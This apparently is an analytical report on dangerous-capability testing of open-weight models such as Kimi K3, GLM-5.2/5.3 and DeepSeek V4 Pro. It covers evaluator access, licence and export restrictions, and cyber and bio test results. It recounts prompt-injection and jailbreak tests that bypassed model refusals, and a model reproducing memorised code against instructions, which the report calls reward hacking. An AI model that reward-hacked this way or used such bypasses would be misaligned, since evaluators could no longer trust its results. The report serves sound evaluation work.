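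The institutes' most striking finding also depended partly on luck. They judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking weakly defended company networks because it completed the simulation once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, it had a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten. The institutes would then have had to report that no open-weight model had completed the simulation, even though Kimi K3 would have been just as dangerous.

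Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is also less certain than it looks. If ExploitBench consisted of 41 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of the difference between 32% and 24% would be about ten percentage points, which is larger than the difference. The actual uncertainty is smaller, because the benchmark gives partial credit and both models faced the same flaws. Kimi K3 also did better on the simulated network, so it was probably the better hacker. More attempts would have settled the question, and they would have been easier to run on downloaded weights.

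### Closed models without their safeguards

UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models whose system-level safeguards had been switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Switching them off makes sense if the aim is to compare capabilities, since refusals would otherwise count as failures.

Most outside evaluators have to test the public version of a closed model, with its filters on. Suppose a closed model can complete 80 of 100 hacking tasks, but its filters block 40 of those 80. An outside evaluator would give it 40%. An open-weight model that completes 50 tasks and refuses none would score 50% and appear to be ahead. An institute that tested the closed model with the filters off would find the open-weight model 30 points behind. To interpret A Security's ranking, in which a cheap DeepSeek model beat five closed ones, readers would need to know how often the closed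 models refused.

The outsider's comparison is still useful for estimating what the closed model offers a criminal without special access. That criminal also has to deal with the filters, so 40% may be a fair estimate unless there is an easy way around them. Defenders can use the 80% figure to judge what might be possible once an open-weight model catches up. A published comparison should therefore state whether the safeguards were on, as the joint assessment does.

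The institutes get this access through voluntary arrangements. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of known weaknesses. Because a company can refuse such access, an evaluator that depends on it may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company.

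### Three levels of evaluator access

Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means. They distinguish access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing, then combine the three into access levels. Model access may be black-box (sending prompts and reading the output), grey-box (some view of the model's internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune it) or white-box (full access to the internals).

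| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training and with filters off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the sensitive topics in the training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and the probabilities the model gives to each word | Substantial, such as the methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
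| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

In practice, evaluators often get less. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, outside evaluators had one week. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they mainly find obvious problems. They think AL2 is already feasible for the leading companies, but no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

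The taxonomy is mainly about closed models, but it shows how uneven access to open ones can be. Someone who downloads V4 Pro gets white-box access to the model for as long as they like, but not DeepSeek's training data or internal test reports. They can't tell from the weights whether the company trained the model on material about viruses. According to Charnock and colleagues, more of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for a lack of another.

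Before the weights are public, access to an open-weight model can be worse than AL1. A tester who signs up for the developer's service as an ordinary customer gets prompts and outputs, but can't turn off the filters or ask for a version without refusals. Usage limits may also prevent the tester from running enough attempts for a reliable result. The institutes had five working days with Kimi K3, a quarter of the 20 that the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

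### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without publishing its weights. In a blog post quoted by SemiAnalysis (2026), Z.ai said the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks" and that customers could meanwhile use the model through its own services. KIberblick confirms that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

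During the delay, Z.ai let only selected security partners use the model's most sensitive hacking functions. Everyone else got a version with added safeguards against malicious requests. That version was enough for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to publish a score for general ability on 18 August. It was less suitable for measuring hacking ability, because an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the model was refusing a task or unable to do it.

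When the weights came out, the public therefore had to rely mostly on Z.ai's own account of how dangerous GLM-5.3 was. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The two institutes had also obtained 24.4% for GLM-5.2 in July, so Z.ai's results are probably comparable with theirs, unless Z.ai copied their number. If they are comparable, GLM-5.3 was already well ahead of Kimi K3. CAISI's assessment appeared 20 days after the weights were released. CAISI may have started testing earlier, but none of its findings are known to have reached the public in time to influence the release.

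Two weeks is also only ten working days, half of what the Code recommends. A longer delay would have helped, but so would giving evaluators the weights at the start. A developer that plans to publish its weights has less reason to refuse this than companies with closed models, which worry that someone might steal the weights or learn trade secrets from them. An early leak would still take away the option of not releasing the model, but Z.ai could have reduced that risk by letting evaluators work on its premises or on secured servers. They could then have fine-tuned GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals and measured its hacking ability while Z.ai could still decide to keep the weights private.

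## National restrictions on who may test which model

An evaluator with enough hardware to run a model may still lack permission to use it. Some developers' licences exclude certain territories, and several governments have banned a developer's app or website, mostly from official devices. Both kinds of restriction can hinder testing of open-weight models. American developers refuse to serve users in China, and they offer some of their most capable closed models only to approved organisations. These limits on closed models make it harder to compare open-weight models with the best closed ones.

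### Meta's licence and the EU

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) grants no licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta published, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so such a company has no right to run either one, even for a text-only test.

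The clause applies based on where a company is based, not where its staff work. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based outside the EU may have developers in its EU office work with the models. A security company based in Boston could therefore have its Berlin office test Llama 4 for hacking ability, but a company based in Berlin could not run the same test. The Berlin company could use a product that someone else had built on Llama 4, because the clause exempts end users, but it would then be testing the product, including any filters its maker had added.

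The clause mentions only individuals and companies, so it's unclear whether it covers a public university or a government institute in the EU. Meta invites researchers, academic institutions and government agencies to ask for permission if its terms prohibit what they want to do, and it decides case by case. This may well be enough for a large institute, but it gives Meta a say in whether the test takes place, which developers of open-weight models normally don't have.

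Another part of the policy could cause trouble for evaluators in any country. Users may not create malicious code or "intentionally circumvent or remove" safety measures, and the policy has no exception for research. Fine-tuning Llama 4 to stop it refusing requests, a normal step in a worst-case test, seems to break this rule. Meta is unlikely to sue an institute over a careful safety test, but a small non-profit's lawyers may not want to rely on that.

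When Meta announced in 2024 that it would keep its multimodal models out of the EU, it blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The UK got the models despite similar data protection laws, so the wording of the privacy rules can't be the whole explanation. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests that the AI Act's requirements motivated the later exclusion. That is plausible, since a developer that licenses nobody in the EU can argue that it never offered the model there.

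Meta has since relaxed its terms for newer products. In July 2026 it removed a similar EU restriction from the terms of its hosted service, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence has no territorial limits, so European evaluators can test Muse Glimmer freely, but the older Llama models keep their EU restriction.

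### Tencent's excluded territories

Tencent (2025) went further in its licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator. The licence applies everywhere except the EU, the UK and South Korea. Unlike Meta's clause, this restriction depends on where people use the model, so the Boston company's Berlin office could not test it either. Like Llama 4's licence, it also prohibits users from circumventing the safeguards or generating malware.

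The licence also forbids people to use, distribute or display the model's "Output or results" outside the Territory. Read literally, this could stop an American evaluator who had tested the model lawfully from showing its outputs to colleagues in London. Yet Tencent states that it claims no rights in outputs. Any dispute would go to the Hong Kong courts, and it's hard to say how they would reconcile the two provisions. Ordinary users are also confused. In *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asked whether someone in the EU could publish videos made with an earlier Tencent model or should avoid the model altogether.

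Tencent has given no clear public reason for choosing these places. All three have strict data protection laws, and the EU and South Korea have also passed broad AI laws, so the company may have wanted to avoid legal risk in markets that mattered less to it. If so, it later changed its mind. *Hy3 preview*, a language model released on 23 April 2026, still used Tencent's own licence. The finished Hy3 followed on 6 July under Apache 2.0, and Tencent (2026) named a South Korean company among the partners distributing it.

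According to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*, the change removed geographic restrictions that had hindered adoption. A user in the EU thanked Tencent on *Hy3*'s Hugging Face page for listening to feedback. European evaluators had to wait more than ten weeks before they could lawfully test a model of this design.

They could not have relied on the label "open-source" for a warning, because Tencent used it for the preview too. Tencent has since applied the label to Hy4 preview, so an evaluator still has to read each licence.

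### Kimi K3 and large hosting companies

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts companies by what they sell and how much they earn. Willison (2026) quotes a clause on "Model as a Service" businesses, which sell access to models running on their own servers. If such a business and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

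The clause shouldn't affect an institute that runs K3 on its own machines, because the institute doesn't sell access to the model. It is less clear whether the clause applies to a large cloud company's security team. The company probably earns far more than $20 million, and testing K3 to protect paying customers could count as a commercial purpose even if the team publishes the results.

The clause can also affect evaluators who rely on other companies' servers. Willison counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, so evaluators had several hosts to choose from at first. But the larger American hosts now depend on a contract with a Chinese company. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that if the US put Moonshot on a list of entities Americans can't do business with, a contract to host its model would clearly count as doing business. An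 evaluator with its own copy of the weights would be less exposed to that risk.

| Model | Licence | Territory excluded | Other terms that matter to evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | EU-based people and companies | No removal of safety measures, no malicious code |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent's own | EU, UK and South Korea | No circumventing safeguards, no use of outputs in the excluded places |
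| Hy3 preview | Tencent's own | At least the EU | Not known |
| Hy3 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | None known | Large hosting companies need an agreement |
| GLM-5.2 | MIT | None | None |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None | None |

### Why a criminal can ignore the licence

Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports that the Hugging Face pages for Meta's Llama 3.2 multimodal models had a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU, and that the site blocked the download. Someone in Paris who wants to use the model for fraud can connect through a server in another country or look for a reposted copy, and breaking a software licence adds little to the risk they already run.

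A lawful evaluator could use the same tricks, but it has funders, a legal department and a reputation to consider. Its results are also of little use unless it publishes them, and a published report on a model it had no licence to run is evidence of the breach. A criminal can keep quiet about which model he used, so the exclusion most affects people who want to tell the public what the model can do.

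The restriction has some effect on misuse, although an attacker needs only one copy of the model. A download block may put off casual users, and the licence discourages European companies from building products on the model, which limits how many people come across it.

The legal risk to evaluators may be smaller than the licence terms suggest. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, since they are set by a training program rather than written by a person. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only people who have agreed to it, and someone who got the file from a third party might not have. Few public institutes would want to test this in court, though. A sentence in each licence permitting good-faith safety testing would remove most of the problem and burden the developer very little.

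### What the bans on DeepSeek cover

Most government restrictions on DeepSeek date from early 2025, shortly after the release of R1, and mainly concern the company's app and website. In January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order doesn't appear to affect researchers in Italy who run the weights on their own computers, because they send DeepSeek no data. In February, South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended, and it returned to the stores in April.

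Australia and Taiwan instead restricted their own public sectors. Australia told government bodies to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" from their systems and devices. "Products" might include the weights, so a government evaluator there would be wise to get an exemption or written advice before testing them. Taiwan's ban covered government agencies, state-owned companies and public schools, so it may affect researchers at public universities. Private companies in both countries could still test the model.

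Several US agencies, including the Navy and NASA, blocked their staff from using DeepSeek. Reuters reported in March 2025 that bureaus of the Commerce Department had banned it from government devices. CAISI, which is part of that department, still published its evaluation of several DeepSeek models that September and ran V4 Pro's weights the following April. This is good evidence that a ban on ordinary office use need not stop a government from testing a model.

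The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and other rival countries but would allow exceptions for research and testing.

A ban on the app matters more before the weights are public. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, a government evaluator barred from any use of Moonshot's service would have had to wait for the weights.

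### Where the US proposals stand

The US has not banned Chinese open-weight models. Since 2025, according to The Decoder, American officials have considered discouraging their use by putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, or imposing security requirements and legal liability on American companies that host the models.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the US government had not put developers on the Entity List over allegations that they had distilled American models. A Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, describes a milder plan that would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters couldn't establish whether the plan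 was gaining support, and officials had not imposed any restriction or punishment.

These measures would have very different effects on evaluators. A disclosure rule would hardly matter to an institute that already publishes the names of the models it tests. Liability for hosts could lead American companies to stop offering Chinese models, and evaluators without their own hardware would then have to use foreign hosts. Full sanctions could make it illegal for an American evaluator to pay a Chinese developer for early access.

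The Entity List restricts exports of American technology to the listed companies, but not the use of their products. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and CAISI has still tested its GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 models. Evaluators might need to be careful about sending technical material to a listed company, including test tasks typed into its hosted service. This is another reason to download the weights.

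### China's draft export controls

China may restrict foreign evaluators' access to open weights before the US does. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with a public consultation until 15 November. The technical thresholds for models include 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters, and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

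If meeting any one of these criteria is enough, Kimi K3 would qualify with its 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot might need government approval before publishing the weights of a model like it. DeepSeek V4 Pro is smaller and probably used too little compute, so it would qualify only through its ranking.

Under the draft, foreigners could still use some AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces. An evaluator in London might therefore be able to send prompts to a leading Chinese model but not download it, which would make the model about as hard to test as closed American models are now. The leaderboard criterion would make this restriction most likely to affect the most capable models, which evaluators most want to examine.

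Such controls would come too late for weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. A rule that applies before publication could stop a dangerous model from spreading. But unless it exempted evaluators, it would also prevent foreign institutes from checking whether the model was dangerous.

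### How the US cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Foreign evaluators can suddenly lose access to an American closed model. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to both models. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, the order came in an unpublished letter that required Anthropic to get an export licence before making the models available to any foreign person anywhere.

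A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions when Mondaq described the episode in July. So for almost three weeks, most foreign evaluators could not have used either model for comparison, even if they were willing to pay.

It makes sense for trusted-access programmes like the one for Mythos 5 to give a model that is very good at hacking to defenders before everyone else. But these programmes also mean that only some evaluators can measure the real frontier. An outsider might compare Kimi K3 with the best publicly sold model and conclude that the gap is small, when a few dozen institutions are already using a more capable model.

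Developers of open-weight models can run such programmes only until they publish the weights. Z.ai's programme for GLM-5.3 lasted two weeks.

### Which American models Chinese evaluators can test

American developers have kept their services out of China for longer. OpenAI doesn't list mainland China among the places it supports, and it began blocking traffic from unsupported places in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restrictions on Claude to companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate.

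Anthropic explained that governments can force companies under their control to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could use its models to help build competing ones. Distillation has since become a bigger part of the argument. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude in October 2026 and responded by stopping users from editing conversation history. This could inconvenience honest evaluators in every country, because some tests work by editing an earlier part of a conversation to see how the model's behaviour changes.

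Despite these terms, Chinese evaluators have tested American closed models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report of July 2025 and the monitoring reports that Concordia AI began publishing that November both include models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Chinese ones. The evaluators probably used ordinary paid access, perhaps through a foreign partner or a reseller. Testing through a reseller would involve the same uncertainty as testing through any other hosting company.

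Chinese evaluators are probably limited more by which version of an American model they can test. None is known to have an agreement like those that let UK AISI and CAISI test American models with their safeguards off. American models may therefore refuse some tasks and score lower in Chinese reports, making Chinese open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. The size of this effect is a guess, because nobody has published results from a Chinese and an American institute running the same test with safeguards on and off.

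Chinese evaluators face fewer obstacles with American open-weight models. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Meta's territorial clause for Llama 4 applies only to the EU, so it prevents a company in Paris from running the weights but not a laboratory in Shanghai.

### Gaps that restrictions may not explain

These restrictions are well documented, but their effect on published testing is mostly inferred. None of the open-weight model assessments described so far cites a territorial licence or a government ban as the reason for leaving a model out. The closest case is the Kimi K3 assessment, which UK AISI and CAISI cut short because of the model's hosting setup, without mentioning any legal obstacle.

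UK AISI has not published an assessment of Tencent's models. The licence for the older ones excluded British users, which could explain why UK AISI didn't test them. But UK AISI chooses open-weight models that it expects to lead at hacking, and according to a VentureBeat headline, Hy3 beat GLM-5.2 "everywhere except coding". UK AISI would probably have picked GLM-5.2 even if Tencent had allowed British users from the start.

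Muse Glimmer also seems to have no published dangerous-capability results, although anyone in the world may download, run and fine-tune it, and it needs far less hardware than Kimi K3. No licence or ban prevented testing, so evaluators most likely chose to spend their time on larger models.

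## Which risks are tested: cyberattack, biology, chemistry and loss of control

Evaluators who test open-weight models for dangerous capabilities usually test whether the models can hack. The five organisations known to have assessed GLM-5.3 all reported on its hacking ability, and UK AISI and CAISI ran only cyber tests on Kimi K3. UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models on 70 short tasks, in areas such as web exploitation and cryptography, and on several simulated networks. It warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from the comparison, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

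Hacking is comparatively easy to test because a script can check whether the model found the flag hidden in the target system, and evaluators can attack their own computers without endangering anyone. Checking whether a laboratory procedure would work requires experts to read it or people to carry it out. Cyber results also have an obvious audience in the people who defend computer systems. UK AISI presents the gap between open and closed models as the time that defenders have to prepare.

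### What CAISI tested in GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, is much broader, covering general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against misuse in cyber and biology. The table gives capability scores in percent for GLM-5.2, its open-weight rival V4 Pro and three American closed models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
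|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (browser exploits) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (capture the flag) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
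| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Three mathematics contests | 95.5–98.6 | 95.7–97.1 | 95.7–97.3 | 96.4–100 | 95.0–99.5 |

GLM-5.2 trailed all three American models on both cyber benchmarks, and CAISI states without qualification that it is significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed models. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" ahead of other open-weight models. It doesn't explain this uncertainty, but its evidence on one of those models, V4 Pro, was incomplete. V4 Pro has no ExploitBench score, and CAISI estimated its CTF-Archive score from only some of the tasks.

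The ExploitBench figure for GLM-5.2 is also uncertain. CAISI reported 21.4%, with an error of 0.9 points, but UK AISI and CAISI reported 24% about two weeks later. The difference is about three times the stated error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, and the settings may have changed. It is small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, but it is about a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

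For the hijacking tests, CAISI gave each model a simulated workspace and hid an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. This search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

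CAISI's findings on cyber safeguards depend heavily on how the user phrases the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Yet it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 turns each. The tasks required working exploits but didn't state a criminal purpose, and a real attacker would have no reason to state one either.

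GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. The benchmark measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 knows more biology. CAISI scored detail by counting the relevant keywords in an answer, so a long, confident answer with a fatal mistake could score well.

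According to the appendices, CAISI tested no versions of the models with their trained refusals removed. It measured the American models' capabilities with their additional filters off, and their safeguards with the filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any added filter, and warns that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results. CAISI treats its safeguard findings as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested the safeguards only with prompts.

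### Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 and the problem of cheating

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests: short technical tasks, attacks in several stages, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. GLM-5.2 did best on the short tasks. In Irregular's October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, the main result came from the multi-stage attacks.

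The company tested the officially released weights in 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none, according to Pogorelec. In those three, it started from one compromised application, reached internal services, found other routes through the simulated network and coordinated work on several machines. It also wrote its own scripts and fixed them when they failed.

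The model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, but this doesn't show how often it succeeded. One success in 20 attempts counts as completing a scenario, and neither Pogorelec nor AsiaOne gives the number of attempts. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The scenarios were not identical, so the two results can't show exactly how far apart the models are, but the difference is large enough to matter.

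Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the evaluators had planted in open-source code. The model had probably seen much of that code in training, and if it remembers the original, it can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed. This doesn't work on an undiscovered flaw in real software, because the remembered original contains the same flaw. A high score on planted flaws may therefore overstate how many new ones the model would find.

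Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs whose transcripts Irregular reviewed. In some runs it gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, but in others it only supported a finding the model had already reached. If a model found 50 of 100 planted flaws and used remembered code in 40 of those successes, it might have found anywhere from 10 to 50 without that memory. Evaluators can narrow this range by testing on unpublished code. Cutting off internet access doesn't help, because the remembered code is stored in the model's weights.

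Using remembered code didn't break any rules in those tests. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced it word for word and reached correct answers that way. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score while bypassing what the task was meant to measure.

An evaluator then has to decide how to score a correct answer obtained by cheating. Counting it as a success can exaggerate the model's skill, but counting it as a failure can hide a real danger, because an attacker doesn't care whether the model followed the rules of a test. For example, a model that breaks into the scoring software to steal the flag has shown that it can break into software, even though it didn't solve the exercise as intended. It makes sense to publish scores with and without the runs that involved cheating, along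 with a description of what the model did.

Closed models also cheat. Irregular saw them use remembered code too, and the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the testing company Gray Swan, shows that cheating rates vary widely among recent closed models. In 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

### Why results on biology and chemistry are scarce

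Evaluators can't publish much about their most sensitive biology tests, because a reader could learn which problems matter from a good set of questions and get help solving them from a good set of answers. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI gives the number of requests in its cyber safeguards test and the kinds of activity they cover, but gives neither for biology. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the biology questions were difficult or whether the answers would have been hard to find in a textbook.

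Less sensitive benchmarks have a different problem, which is that the best models already do very well on them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues studied this in a report for the research institute RAND. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still separate the models. They used item response theory, the same general method that CAISI uses for its capability scale. Under CAISI's version of the formula, if a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the information that one answer gives about its capability is

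p(1 − p).

How much an evaluator learns from a question can be measured by multiplying the model's chance of getting it right by its chance of getting it wrong. The result is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, but only about 0.02 for one it gets right 98% of the time, so an evaluator would need about 13 of the easy questions to learn as much as from one of the harder ones.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on only two benchmarks that include biology or chemistry and check whether the answers are right: GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2, V4 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview all scored between 90% and 93%, although their scores on PortBench ranged from 42% to 80%. Judged by GPQA Diamond alone, the open-weight models appear to have caught up with two of the three American ones. Neither GPQA Diamond nor FrontierScience measures whether a model could help with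 dangerous laboratory work.

The most direct way to test whether language models help people do laboratory work is to have people try it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to viruses between June and August 2025. Some could use language models and others only the internet. In the model group, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

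Those percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so only nine people finished. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the model group. The trial therefore found no evidence that the models helped people complete the workflow, but its results are also consistent with the models nearly doubling the completion rate. UK AISI's finding that models help non-experts write feasible protocols doesn't contradict the trial, because the trial tested laboratory work.

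A more precise trial would need many more participants, which means more laboratory space, supervision and money. It would also take time that evaluators of open-weight models rarely have. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 after about two months, less time than the trial ran. An evaluator might reasonably save such trials for a few leading models and use cheaper tests to judge whether another model is at least as capable. But those tests would have to predict laboratory performance, which is hard to show without running more trials.

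### What DualChem measured

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the American centre, partly fills the gap between quiz questions and laboratory trials. Its 600 questions cover tasks such as designing molecules, purifying substances and checking results (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

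Scale tested people as well as models. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% unaided and about 48% with a model's help. The models alone averaged about 50%, so the participants may mostly have passed on what the model told them.

Sehwag found only a weak connection between whether a model spotted a risk and whether it refused to answer. The models also judged the seriousness of risks poorly when measured against expert ratings. Scale's researchers found no increase in refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

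Sehwag's announcement reports the results of more than 30 models as a group and doesn't identify which were open-weight, so its averages can't show how open-weight models compare with closed ones. This omission matters most for the top score, because if the top-scoring model is open-weight, anyone can get that level of help without a filter.

### Biological models that aren't chatbots

An evaluator who picks leading chatbots will miss open-weight biological foundation models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. These models can't hold a conversation or type commands into a computer, so they can't take UK AISI's cyber tests or earn a useful score on a general index like Epoch's. Selection rules based on those tests would therefore exclude even the best biological models.

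*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposes BioRiskEval, a framework for testing these models. It measures how well a model performs on tasks about viruses, covering genetic sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of disease. Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether leaving hazardous data out of training makes a model safe, especially if someone later fine-tunes it.

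Wei and colleagues found that current data filtering may not work very well. In some cases, fine-tuning quickly restored the knowledge that the developers had left out. They also found some of the relevant information in the model before any fine-tuning, using a linear probe, a simple formula trained to read information from a model's internal calculations. A model can therefore give poor answers in an ordinary test and still contain information that a skilled user could extract.

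This result should concern anyone who tests a filtered model only as released. It doesn't show that filtering fails equally on chatbots, which learn from different data and for which some studies have found more encouraging results. Being able to predict a property of a virus is also far from being able to make one. But the developers of biological models rely on filtering as a main protection, and once the weights are public, they can't add another protection that every user must keep.

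### Safeguard tests are not capability tests

Much of the published evidence on biology and chemistry concerns refusals, which are far cheaper to test than laboratory skills. For example, in *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4 Pro for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, using harmful requests about cyberattack, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

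DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked every direct request. The testers then tried three ways of bypassing its safeguards, none of which needed much technical skill, and succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area. The slowest attack took about two and a half hours of work. The fastest reused a jailbreak that someone had posted for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes.

The same model thus had nearly perfect safeguards in one test and almost none in another. Struppek and colleagues found that bypassing the safeguards barely reduced V4 Pro's performance in biology, chemistry and coding. This rules out that the attacks worked only by making the model produce nonsense, but it doesn't show that V4 Pro's advice on weapons would work.

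All the attacks were run through DeepSeek's own service. The result is therefore most useful to DeepSeek, which can improve that service, and to companies that build products on the model. A criminal who runs the weights himself can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, so he would gain little from a jailbreak.

In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. That comparison makes Anthropic's own products look good, and it matters little to an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 himself. The finding on cyberattack capability is more worrying. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos.

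Gray Swan has the broadest coverage of chemical and biological safeguards. By early December 2026, it had tested 54 models in each area to measure how likely a single attempt was to get past the safeguards. Its main list of catastrophic risks also includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not cyberattack, so its priorities are almost the opposite of the government institutes'. The table shows which risks the assessments cover, and whether they measured capability, safeguards or the model's behaviour.

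| Assessment | Cyberattack | Biology | Chemistry | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 | Capability, safeguards | Safeguards | None | None |
| UK AISI: GLM-5.2, V4 Pro | Capability | None | None | None |
| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 | Capability, safeguards | None | None | None |
| Pogorelec, on Irregular's tests: GLM-5.3 | Capability | None | None | Behaviour (following instructions) |
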